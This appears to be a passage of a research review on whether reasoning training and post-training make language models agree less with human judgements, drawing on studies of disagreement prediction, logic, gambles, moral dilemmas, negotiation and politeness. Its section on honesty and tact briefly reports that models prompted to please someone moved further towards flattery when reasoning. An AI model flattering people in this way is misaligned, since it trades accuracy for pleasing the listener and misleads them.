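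Other measures improved more. Thinking raised the variance of Gemma 4's answers from 83% to 93% of the variance in people's answers. Qwen 3 with thinking on had the highest correlation with respondents' answers, 0.590, compared with 0.504 for the same setup without thinking. That setup was the best of many, so the typical gain is probably smaller. Thinking also made each prediction 3 to 21 times slower, depending on the model.

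*OmniSimulator* (2026), a paper on imitating individual users from long records of their behaviour, reports little or no consistent gain from thinking in Qwen3 models of several sizes. In some cases the thinking version did worse.

In conversations where one person tries to persuade another, the effect of thinking longer depends on what the model has to infer. In *PerSo* (2026), thinking raised accuracy at identifying emotions from 41.0% to 48.75% for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, and from 35.75% to 41.25% for the 35-billion-parameter one. But the smaller model's accuracy at identifying intentions fell from 73.75% to 66.5%. Accuracy is measured against a right answer for each item, so these figures are weaker evidence about questions on which people reasonably differ.

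*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that switching thinking on in 11 models had no overall effect on their emotional support. It reports large losses only in comparisons between separately trained models.

### Predicting where people will disagree

Ni and colleagues tested whether models can predict how a group of human raters will split. One of their five datasets covers hate speech, another covers preferences between chatbot replies, and the other three cover whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion.

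They drew 1,000 random items and 200 divided ones from each dataset. An item was divided if at least two raters disagreed with the majority and this minority made up between a third and a half of the raters. The models received the original labelling guidelines and a request to consider why people might disagree.

Ni and colleagues paired an RLVR model with an RLHF model at each of five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The models in each pair shared a base model but differed in post-training. The RLVR models came from the DeepSeek-R1 series, and the four smaller ones were only trained to imitate the largest. The RLHF models answered once immediately and once after reasoning step by step. Five datasets, five sizes, and prompts with or without labelled examples gave 50 matched comparisons.

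When the models stated percentages, the RLVR models did worse on divided items, coming closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. On random items, they predicted the majority label better in 36%. They tracked the amount of disagreement better in 40%, which is not significantly different from 50%. But step-by-step reasoning helped the RLHF models. It brought them closer to the human split in 70% of comparisons on divided items and 72% on random ones, and improved their majority labels in 66%.

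Ni and colleagues conclude that RLVR-style reasoning makes models worse at predicting disagreement, but the results in the table are more mixed. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual share of raters who said yes on divided items, for prompts without labelled examples. The first three rows average over all five model sizes.

| | Chatbot replies | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
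|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF models, immediate answer | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| RLHF models, step by step | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
| RLVR models | 0.240 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.246 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.109 | 0.256 | 0.166 | 0.191 | 0.153 |

The RLVR models do worse than step-by-step RLHF models on all five datasets, but better than RLHF models that answer immediately on four, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. When the prompt includes labelled examples, the RLVR models do worse than the ones that answer immediately on four datasets, and the average advantage of step-by-step reasoning almost disappears.

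A model that always answered 50% would also beat every prompted row in the table. Because the minority share on these items is at least a third, its error could never exceed 0.167. Such a model could not identify which items divide people, and the prompted models were not told that these items did. But the comparison shows that this test favours answers near 50%, and the RLVR models may score badly mainly because they give more extreme percentages.

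Two other results fit that explanation. On random items, which include many that people agree about, the RLVR models came closer to the human percentages in 62% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues describe the results on these items as mixed, with no significant advantage for RLVR, but they mark this one as significant at the 5% level in their table. The correlation between predicted and actual variance is a better test of whether a model can identify contested items, since a model that always answered 50% would get no credit. Averaged across model sizes, the RLVR models have a higher correlation than step-by-step RLHF models on every dataset except chatbot replies, though some of the differences are tiny. So the study gives good evidence that these models understate how divided people are on contested items, but much weaker evidence that they can't identify which items are contested.

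RLVR models did better when the task had a single target. When Ni and colleagues asked for the most likely label and sampled answers repeatedly, the RLVR models predicted the majority label better in 62.5% of comparisons.

Making the reasoning even longer didn't help much. Ni and colleagues extended it by inserting the word "Wait" in place of the marker that ends a model's thinking, a trick that improves results in mathematics. On divided items, the models did better in 60% of comparisons after one extension and in 57.5% after two, but neither result was statistically significant. They also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its RLHF counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, made different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's answers focused on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's addressed how people from different backgrounds might react.

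Training on human labels helped more than reasoning did. Ni and colleagues trained two small models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, on thousands of items to predict the share of raters who would say yes. On random items, DeBERTa's predicted variance correlated at 0.554 with the actual variance for hate speech, compared with 0.461 for the best prompted model. For negative emotion, the correlations were 0.530 and 0.444. But fine-tuning barely helped the small models predict which chatbot replies people would disagree over. DeBERTa's correlation on that task was 0.020, compared with 0.230 for the best prompted model. The small models also did worse than most prompted models on hate speech items that divided raters, as the table shows.

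Making the prompted models larger mainly improved their predictions of the majority label. These predictions improved with size in 87% of 30 settings, while predictions of how people split on divided items improved in 57%.

### When logic and ordinary understanding differ

The losses are clearer when a formally correct answer would strike most people as wrong. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, if you are obliged to tell the truth, then you are also obliged to tell the truth or lie. This follows because an obligation is something that holds in every acceptable situation, and if you tell the truth in all of them, then "you tell the truth or you lie" is also true in all of them. To most people, though, the conclusion sounds as if lying would be fine.

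In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested models on ten patterns of argument, with 20 examples of each. The models had to decide whether one statement followed from another, answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Logic and everyday understanding agree on four of the patterns and conflict on the other six. In two of these six, the argument is formally valid but sounds wrong. In the other four, it is formally invalid but sounds right, as when someone hears "You may have cake or fruit" and concludes that they may have cake.

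The study includes two pairs of models, one from the Olmo family and one from Qwen3. The two models in each pair share a base, but one had reasoning training and the other was a chat model that reasoned step by step when asked. The table shows how often each model's answers matched the everyday answers.

| | Olmo 3.1, chat | Olmo 3.1, reasoning | Qwen3, chat | Qwen3, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
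| Valid but sounds wrong | 42.5% | 22.5% | 66.7% | 2.5% |
| Invalid but sounds right | 47.9% | 34.6% | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| Both kinds together | 46.1% | 30.6% | 59.2% | 27.5% |
| Both kinds, told to answer as people naturally would | 64.2% | 74.7% | 80.3% | 75.6% |

When logic and everyday understanding agreed, all four models matched the expected answer at least 95% of the time. When they conflicted, the reasoning model did worse than the chat model in both pairs. The figures for Olmo probably understate the difference, because its chat model chose neither answer on about 20% of the conflicting items, and Ozeki and colleagues count "undetermined" as a mismatch.

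The last row suggests that much of the loss comes from how reasoning models interpret the question. "Does B follow from A?" could be a question about logic or about what a speaker means, and reasoning models usually treat it as a question about logic. When told to consider what people would naturally infer, the Olmo reasoning model overtook its chat counterpart, and the Qwen3 reasoning model came close to matching its own. A rise from 27.5% to 75.6% is large, although, as Ozeki and colleagues emphasise, everyday instructions still work less well than instructions to follow strict logic, which three of these four models followed at least 92% of the time. OpenAI's two gpt-oss reasoning models also improved, but reached only about 50%.

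When prompted to decide which kind of reasoning was more appropriate, the Olmo reasoning model gave the everyday answer on 74% of conflicting items, and the Qwen3 reasoning model did so on 39%.

Step-by-step prompting had more mixed effects on the chat models. On average, it brought them closer to everyday judgement on valid arguments that sound wrong, raising their match on the obligation pattern from 3% to 50%. But it moved them further away on all four patterns that sound right, for example from 95% to 80% on permissions like the one about cake. In both cases the models accepted fewer conclusions, which raised agreement where people reject the conclusion and lowered it where people accept it. The gain on one kind of argument therefore isn't evidence that the models understood people better.

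None of these percentages is based on a sample of human answers. Ozeki and colleagues took the everyday labels from what philosophers and linguists generally say about each pattern, and had people with training in logic select the examples. They acknowledge that they don't know how well each item matches human judgement. The labels are more likely to match it for some patterns than for others. Classical logic allows the inference from "2 + 2 isn't 5" to "If 2 + 2 were 5, there would be a blue car outside", but hardly anyone would make it. It's less obvious that "You may take the train" always implies that you may also not take it. Azin and colleagues' results on sentences with "if", which are based on human ratings, give some independent support.

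### Choosing between gambles

Decades of experiments show that people's choices about money often depart from a formal standard too, namely *expected-utility theory*. Under this theory, a consistent decision-maker gives each outcome a value, multiplies it by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models also depart from this standard.

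Tak and colleagues first tested whether models follow four axioms of rational choice on which the theory rests. Under one of them, transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Models from several families and of several sizes followed the axioms more often with thinking on. The researchers judged the models without thinking too inconsistent to have stable preferences, so they made their detailed measurements on Qwen3-4B, a small model, with thinking on.

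One measurement concerned how the model treats probabilities. Tak and colleagues fitted a function that turns a stated probability p into the weight w(p) it carries in a decision:

w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α]

If α and β are both 1, then w(p) = p and the decision-maker weights each probability at its actual value. People typically give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With illustrative values of α = 0.65 and β = 1, a 1% chance counts as about 7% and a 90% chance as about 79%. The curve fitted to Qwen3-4B was close to a straight line, with little or no distortion.

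The model also showed little *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Tak and colleagues offered it coin tosses that would win an amount G or lose an amount L. In the simplest form of the theory, a person accepts if G is greater than λL, where λ measures how much more losses count. Someone with λ = 2 would risk losing $10 only for a chance to win more than $20. Qwen3-4B behaved much like someone with λ = 1, who would accept any toss with a positive expected value. When the alternative was a guaranteed sum, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded that sum.

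But thinking did not make the model rational in every respect. It priced an object lower when selling it than when buying it, whereas people usually do the opposite. It strongly avoided bets with unknown odds, a tendency that people share but that violates expected-utility theory. It also required less compensation for longer delays, although the larger Qwen3-8B required more, as people do. So its choices didn't consistently resemble either people's or those of an ideal decision-maker.

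Prompting Qwen3-4B to feel an emotion produced an exaggerated version of human behaviour. Fear tends to make people more cautious, but when prompted to be afraid, the model almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Changing its internal activations to represent fear had a smaller and more human-like effect.

The study provides only indirect evidence about agreement with people. Tak and colleagues took the human results from earlier research, and no people answered the questions given to the models. They also report loss aversion and probability weighting only with thinking on, so we can't tell how much thinking changed either. They do compare how models follow the axioms with thinking on and off, and this comparison suggests that thinking reduces agreement with people, who are known to break those axioms. A direct test would need the full distribution of human choices on the same gambles,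 and the models' choices with thinking on and off.

### Moral verdicts mostly stay the same

In the strictest test on moral questions, thinking rarely changed a verdict. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios with thinking off and on. The scenarios included trolley problems, harmless but taboo acts, and policy questions such as the use of autonomous weapons. Each model gave three yes-or-no verdicts per scenario in each mode, and Madur used the majority verdict.

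| Model | Verdicts that changed | Stated moral framework that changed | Average thinking, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether the changed verdicts moved towards people or away from them. Its results do limit how large the effect could be. If a model changes its verdict on 9% of scenarios, its agreement with any fixed set of majority verdicts can rise or fall by at most 9 percentage points. For Claude and Gemini, the limit is one point. These limits apply only to the 100 scenarios and to fairly light thinking. Claude wrote an average of 33 tokens, perhaps two sentences, and Gemini did a little thinking even in the "off" condition because its settings don't allow thinking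 to be turned off completely.

Thinking changed a model's verdict less often than it changed the moral framework the model cited, such as utilitarian or deontological (judging acts by duties and rules rather than by results alone). A study that measured agreement from models' explanations could therefore find a larger effect of thinking than one that measured it from their verdicts.

Madur also found that thinking did not bring models closer to one another overall. The agreement coefficient was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But Madur selected these scenarios for their disagreement, so some of it would probably have disappeared in a second run anyway. With thinking on, the models also disagreed on four of the 79 scenarios where their verdicts had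 been unanimous. Madur notes that the result on disputed scenarios would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

With thinking, the models' verdicts also depended less on details such as a person's race or nationality. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of ten sets of matching scenarios without thinking and on one with it, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two inconsistent sets to one. This may well be an improvement, but people's judgements are sometimes inconsistent in the same way, so more consistent verdicts don't necessarily agree more closely with theirs.

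### The dispute over a "utilitarian turn"

An earlier comparison seemed to show that reasoning dramatically changes a model's moral judgement. In *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026) asked GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, about the trolley problem, in a version with one person on the side track, and the footbridge dilemma, in which saving five people requires pushing a man off a bridge to his death. A *utilitarian* judges acts by their total consequences and so, in the usual simplified account, would sacrifice one person in both cases.

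Pfeffer and colleagues gave each model each dilemma 1,000 times. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man, while o1-mini did so in 40.1% of its answers. The researchers called this a systematic shift in ethical stance that accompanied a leap in logical ability. But the two models differ in much more than reasoning, and the study used only one wording for each dilemma.

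The wording of that prompt mattered a great deal. It named the trolley problem without describing it and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, March 2026) tested the original prompt and three variations on GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. One variation described the dilemma in full, another asked whether the act was morally permissible, and the third listed "No" before "Yes". The table shows the percentage of utilitarian answers for every prompt except the third variation, with each figure based on 100 requests.

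| Model | Trolley, original | Trolley, described | Trolley, "permissible" | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described | Footbridge, "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

On the trolley problem, the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models almost disappears when the prompt describes the dilemma or asks about permissibility. With the original wording, GPT-4o refused to answer or gave no clear answer 69% of the time, so its low score mostly reflects how often it avoided giving advice rather than a moral objection to pulling the lever. GPT-4o-mini, also a non-reasoning model, said yes every time. Himmelreich found that it still said yes when he reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no",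 so its answers may not express a moral view.

The footbridge results are more favorable to the original claim. GPT-4o never gave the utilitarian answer under any wording, while both reasoning models gave it fairly often when the prompt described the dilemma. The original prompt hid much of this difference because o3-mini refused to answer it 86% of the time and o3 refused 55% of the time. But the effect varied with the wording. When the question was about permissibility, o3 gave the utilitarian answer only 9% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini gave it more often than any other model.

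Himmelreich also found by accident that a model's answers can change with the date. GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% nine days later, with the same prompt, settings and model version. He suspects a change in OpenAI's surrounding systems, perhaps its safety filters. This 16-point shift is larger than most of the thinking effects described above, so a fair comparison should run both modes at the same time.

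Neither study asked people the same questions, so it is unclear whether a more utilitarian model would agree with them more or less. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim compared GPT models with human subjects on dilemmas of this kind and found a pronounced mismatch. They describe GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, as outright utilitarian, so a strong utilitarian tendency does not require reasoning training. But *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* found the opposite mismatch on the footbridge dilemma, where ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet firmly refused to push the man while a substantial share of people were willing to. Takemoto's Moral Machine results, which include a human baseline, show reasoning models closer to people mainly when the models are small.

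The comparison depends heavily on the missing human data. If 30% of people would push the man (an invented figure) and every answer other than yes counts as a no, GPT-4o is at a distance of 0.30 from people, because none of its answers are yes. When the dilemma is described in full, 71% of o3-mini's answers are yes, which puts it further away, at 0.41. When the question is about permissibility, 53% of its answers are yes, which puts it closer than GPT-4o, at 0.23.

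## Why might training for correct answers reduce agreement?

Training that rewards one right answer also rewards a model for giving that answer every time, which is a poor way to represent people who disagree. This is the simplest explanation of how a model can get better at mathematics and worse at predicting people, and there is good evidence that post-trained models tend to give answers that vary too little. But their most likely answer also moves away from people's, which the loss of variety alone can't explain. Most of the evidence compares base models with fully post-trained ones, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop in agreement comes from RLVR.

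### Three rewards for a 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. A model answers yes with probability q, so it matches the human distribution when q = 0.6. The value of q that gets the highest average score depends on how the developer grades the answers.

An answer key would give 1 point for the majority label, "yes", and 0 points for "no". The expected reward is then q, the probability that the model says yes, so it is highest when the model always says yes.

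Comparing the model with a randomly drawn person might seem fairer to the minority. The model and the person both say yes with probability 0.6q and both say no with probability 0.4(1 − q), so the expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This also rises all the way to q = 1.

Under the *logarithmic score*, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. On average this comes to

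0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is 0.6/q − 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.6. Of the three rewards, only this one is highest for the faithful model.

| q | Matching the majority label | Matching a random person | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.58 | −0.984 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | −∞ |

Pretraining scores a base model with the logarithmic score, which is the log probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If 60% of writers in the training text said yes, the model scores best by giving yes a probability of 60%. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead scores the model's answers against an answer key, so the model is no longer rewarded for representing the other 40%.

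### What the derivation leaves out

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which slows the drift towards q = 1. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the standard result for the best policy under such a penalty:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Here π₀(x) is the starting model's probability for answer x, r(x) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model has q = 0.6 and the majority answer earns 1 point. The best q is then above 0.6 even when the penalty is strong. It is 0.80 for β = 1, 0.92 for β = 0.5 and above 0.9999 for β = 0.1.

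Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also needs answers that can be checked, as in mathematics and programming. This explanation therefore holds only if the habit of settling on one answer carries over from those tasks to questions without a right answer.

Finally, the derivation applies only to a model's own answers. A model that always says yes can still predict that 60% of people would, so training that makes its own answers more uniform doesn't necessarily make its predictions about other people less accurate.

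### Consensus and division

If training reduces agreement by making a model's answers less varied, the reduction should be larger on questions that divide people more evenly. A model that always gives the majority answer has a total variation distance of 0.05 from human answers that split 95/5, but 0.40 from answers that split 60/40.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on SIMBENCH. They grouped the questions by the normalised entropy of people's answers and calculated the average change in score for each group. Instruction tuning added up to 40 points where people agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.942) and became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8. On a yes-or-no question, that entropy corresponds to a split of roughly 76/24, so a question that splits people 60/40 falls well within the range where instruction tuning lowered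 the average score.

Some of this pattern would appear even if the base models had learned nothing about people. Most of them score fairly close to a uniform guess, which is nearly right whenever people split evenly. The result shows that instruction-tuned models give percentages that are too lopsided on divided questions. It is weaker evidence that base models have learned what people disagree about.

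Hu and colleagues also used mediation analysis to separate the effect instruction tuning has through the entropy of a model's predictions from its other effects. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, which reduced the score by 1.74 points, while its other effects added 6.46 points. They attribute the gain to better instruction following. But only the instruction-tuned models stated percentages, and some of the 6.46 points may come from this difference in method.

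The SIMBENCH results also allow a rough check on RLVR. The Allen Institute for AI published versions of its OLMo 2 models from each stage of training, and Hu and colleagues tested them all.

| OLMo 2 | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion parameters | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
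| 32 billion parameters | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

In the OLMo 2 family, the RLVR stage changed the score by less than 2 points at every model size, far less than the earlier stages did. This is evidence against RLVR as the main cause, at least in this family. However, OLMo 2 is not a reasoning model. Today's reasoning models undergo much longer RLVR, which could have a larger effect.

### Twenty-six million human responses

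Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using a much larger behavioural dataset. The dataset, Psych-201, contains about 25.9 million responses by 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each entry is a transcript of one person's whole session. In one example, a participant judging whether compound words exist rejects "seaplane", a real word, and a good model of people should assign some probability to that mistake.

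Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each human response. The base model predicted the responses better in almost every pair.

The average loss was small. Binz and colleagues measured it with Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, and found 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added vision. By convention, 0.2 counts as small. But the loss has grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models kept improving.

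These figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Binz and colleagues compared each reasoning model with its base model, so the 0.14 reflects all the training between the two, which normally includes instruction tuning. The gap between 0.14 and 0.11 is also too small to support much without a direct test. Because the models had to predict each response straight from the transcript, the results show the effect of training, not of thinking before answering.

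Binz and colleagues found that post-training also made models less accurate at predicting people's choices in experiments with a fixed set of options. Less varied answers therefore can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had only become more certain would keep the same most likely answer and predict people's choices correctly just as often.

Agreement could fall further if the answer key marks the minority answer as correct. The expected reward is then 1 − q, which is highest at q = 0, so the model gives an answer that only 40% of people choose, and its distance from them is 0.60 instead of 0.40. The losses were largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. A key that marks the minority answer as correct would fit the reasoning result, since reasoning experiments often involve shortcuts and biases that an answer key would mark as wrong.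 Binz and colleagues offer a different reason for psycholinguistics, which is that base models are models of human language and later training pulls them away from it.

Post-training on people's own choices has the opposite effect. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on an earlier, smaller version of the dataset, predicted people better than its base model on experiments outside its training data (d = 0.28, standard error 0.10). On SIMBENCH, Centaur scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for its base model and 16.6 for the instruction-tuned version. Hu and colleagues report that Centaur kept the base model's strength on questions that divided people, while instruction tuning helped mainly where people agreed. The reward therefore seems to matter more than further training itself.

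### The textbook answer

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves models towards *normative* behaviour, meaning what people approve of or what theory recommends, and away from what people actually do. They compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In one game, a seller who knows a product's quality recommends it to a buyer, who decides in each round whether to trust the seller. They used token probabilities for both kinds of model, which avoids the mismatch in method on SIMBENCH.

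The table shows how often each kind of model had the higher correlation with people's choices.

| | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games with a single round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The post-trained models' losses in longer games don't seem to come from a general loss of ability, because these models did better on single-round games, lotteries and the opening round of the longer games. In bargaining, for example, they won 61 of 93 comparisons in the first round but only 4 of 86 after that. In later rounds, people respond to how the other player has treated them, and may retaliate or stop trusting that player. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training suppresses such behaviour because human raters wouldn't endorse it.

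The single-round games provide more direct evidence because their *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, could be calculated. Post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. People's choices also followed the equilibrium fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.62, so moving towards it brought the models closer to people in these games.

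Base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation when the prompt told models to predict what a human would do. Misunderstanding the task is therefore unlikely to explain their advantage, although a clearer instruction did help considerably on the logic problems in Ozeki and colleagues' study.

The lottery result seems to conflict with Binz and colleagues, who found losses in every area they tested, including risky choice. The results may differ because the measures do. The logarithmic score heavily penalises a model that is confident and wrong, whereas a correlation can stay high if the model ranks the lotteries correctly but exaggerates every preference. Post-trained models could therefore be better at predicting which lottery is more popular but worse at predicting by how much.

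Shapira and colleagues' post-trained models had mostly gone through supervised and preference training, so the results concern post-training in general, not reasoning models specifically.

### Solving a negotiation or sampling one

*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) distinguishes between two jobs a model might do in a negotiation. A *solver* looks for the best move. A *sampler* produces the range of moves people might plausibly make, including late concessions and imperfect deals. The 60/40 derivation is a simple version of this distinction, with q = 1 for the solver and q = 0.6 for the sampler.

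Andric had five agents negotiate over a regulation for up to 15 turns. On each turn, one agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave. If they didn't agree, an authority would decide. The models came from the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT families, and the scenarios were about limits on bank trading and emergency cuts to electricity.

Without structured notes, 314 of 315 negotiations ended with no agreement. Turning on reasoning did not change the outcome. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-proposal on every turn. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning looked much more human in the electricity scenario. Its agents made some concessions in 14 of the 15 runs, and every run took a different course, but no run ended in agreement. More varied behaviour therefore does not guarantee that a model's outcomes will vary as people's do.

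Agreement was possible under these rules. When the agents kept notes on concessions and open issues, they reached a deal in 141 of 180 runs. Simple scripted agents that conceded more as time ran out reached one in 14 of 15. Raising the randomness of the models' word choices had no effect.

Andric's experiment can't show that reasoning makes models worse samplers, because the models with a reasoning mode never reached agreement even with it off. It also has no human negotiators for comparison. Andric points out that real negotiations over US regulations reach full consensus in about a third of cases, which makes a rate near zero look implausible, but those negotiations involve real stakes, while the agents here lost nothing by leaving the decision to the authority. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that reasoning doesn't fix a model that already samples badly.

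### Honesty over tact

Reasoning training might also change how a model weighs accuracy against kindness in conversation. When a friend asks about a bad cake they baked, for example, an accurate answer may be unkind, and a model trained to be correct might favor accuracy more than people do.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tested this with a mathematical model of polite speech from psychology. The model assumes that a speaker chooses among possible remarks according to a total utility:

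U = ω_inf × information + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × self-presentation

A remark has higher information when it helps the listener work out the speaker's true opinion, and higher kindness when it leaves the listener thinking that opinion is favorable. Self-presentation depends on how well the remark conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The number φ describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. The speaker chooses each remark with a probability proportional to exp(αU), where a higher α means more consistent choices.

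An invented example with a simpler speaker, who cares only about information and kindness, shows how much φ can matter. The cake deserves one star out of five. On hearing "terrible", the listener is 80% sure of one star and expects 1.2 stars on average. On hearing "not amazing", the listener is 30% sure of one star and expects 2.3. If information is the logarithm of the probability given to the true rating, and kindness is the expected number of stars, then the two remarks score

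"terrible": φ ln 0.8 + 1.2(1 − φ)

"not amazing": φ ln 0.3 + 2.3(1 − φ)

The scores are equal at φ = 0.53. Below that value the speaker prefers "not amazing", and above it "terrible".

Murthy and colleagues gave language models situations like this one with eight possible remarks, then estimated the values of φ and the weights that best fitted the models' choices. On average, φ was 0.228 higher with a small reasoning allowance than without reasoning, and 0.211 higher with a medium allowance. Both increases are larger than the difference of 0.13 found in an earlier experiment between people told to be informative (0.49) and people told to be both informative and kind (0.36).

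An earlier version of the study, *Inside you are many wolves*, concluded that reasoning models put information above kindness, but the results varied by company. With reasoning, the Anthropic and OpenAI models put significantly more weight on information, while none of the three weights changed significantly for Google's. The OpenAI and Google tests also compared different models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, so reasoning wasn't the only difference. When the prompt told the models to make someone feel good, a small amount of reasoning moved them further towards flattery. Reasoning may therefore strengthen whichever goal a model already has, with information as the usual default.

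We also can't tell exactly how far the models' default behaviour moved from people's, because every human participant was told which goal to pursue. Murthy and colleagues did find that such instructions changed the models' behaviour much more than people's.

A separate experiment tracked two small open models through preference training. The choice of starting model had a larger lasting effect on the weights than the choice of feedback data or training method. A model's bluntness may therefore depend less on training for correct answers than on the starting model.

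### Models that ignore the examples

*Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024) gave an older explanation that doesn't involve reasoning training. It argued that large models respond to subjective tasks in a fixed way, whatever examples the prompt contains. The researchers tested models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini generation on labelling emotions and moral themes in online posts. The prompts included human labels for other posts, with explanations by an expert.

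Reasoning step by step brought little or no improvement, except for the smallest model on emotions. To find out why, Chochlakis and colleagues shuffled the examples so that the labels and explanations no longer matched the posts. This hardly changed the larger models' predictions. Their answers after correctly matched examples were closer to their answers after shuffled ones than to the human labels.

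Some of the disagreement may come from how the human labels are combined. In a follow-up paper, *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) pointed out that majority labels can be inconsistent. If two of three raters form the majority on some posts and a different two on others, the labels don't reflect any one rater's views, and a model has no clear pattern to learn. The models often matched individual raters better than the majority label, and this tended to be especially true for raters who disagreed with the majority. But inconsistent labels didn't explain the whole gap between these models and a small model with conventional training.

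These experiments used 2023 and 2024 models, and the first used only 100 posts from each dataset. Newer models seem less rigid. In Liu and colleagues' survey comparison, naming the country in the prompt improved the match with Chinese opinion more for GPT-5 than for any other model tested.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about where agreement falls and what would restore it.

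| Explanation | Where agreement should fall most | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost spread | questions that divide people | making the model's probabilities less extreme |
| Shift to the textbook answer | questions where people depart from theory or from approved behaviour | training on what people actually do |
| Honesty over tact | questions where the truth could hurt someone | an instruction about how kind to be |
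| A fixed view of the task | groups whose views differ from the model's | further training, but not examples in the prompt |

The easiest test is to flatten a model's probabilities after training. Dividing the logarithm of the odds by a constant T greater than 1 makes every answer less certain without changing which one is most likely. If 60% of people answer yes and the model gives yes a probability of 95%, a T of about 7.3 brings the model to 60%. If the model gives yes a probability of 5%, no value of T can bring it above 50%. Researchers could fit T on some questions and apply it to others. Any agreement this restores was lost because training made the probabilities too extreme, and any remaining loss needs another explanation. The fall in accuracy that Binz and colleagues found suggests that some loss would remain.

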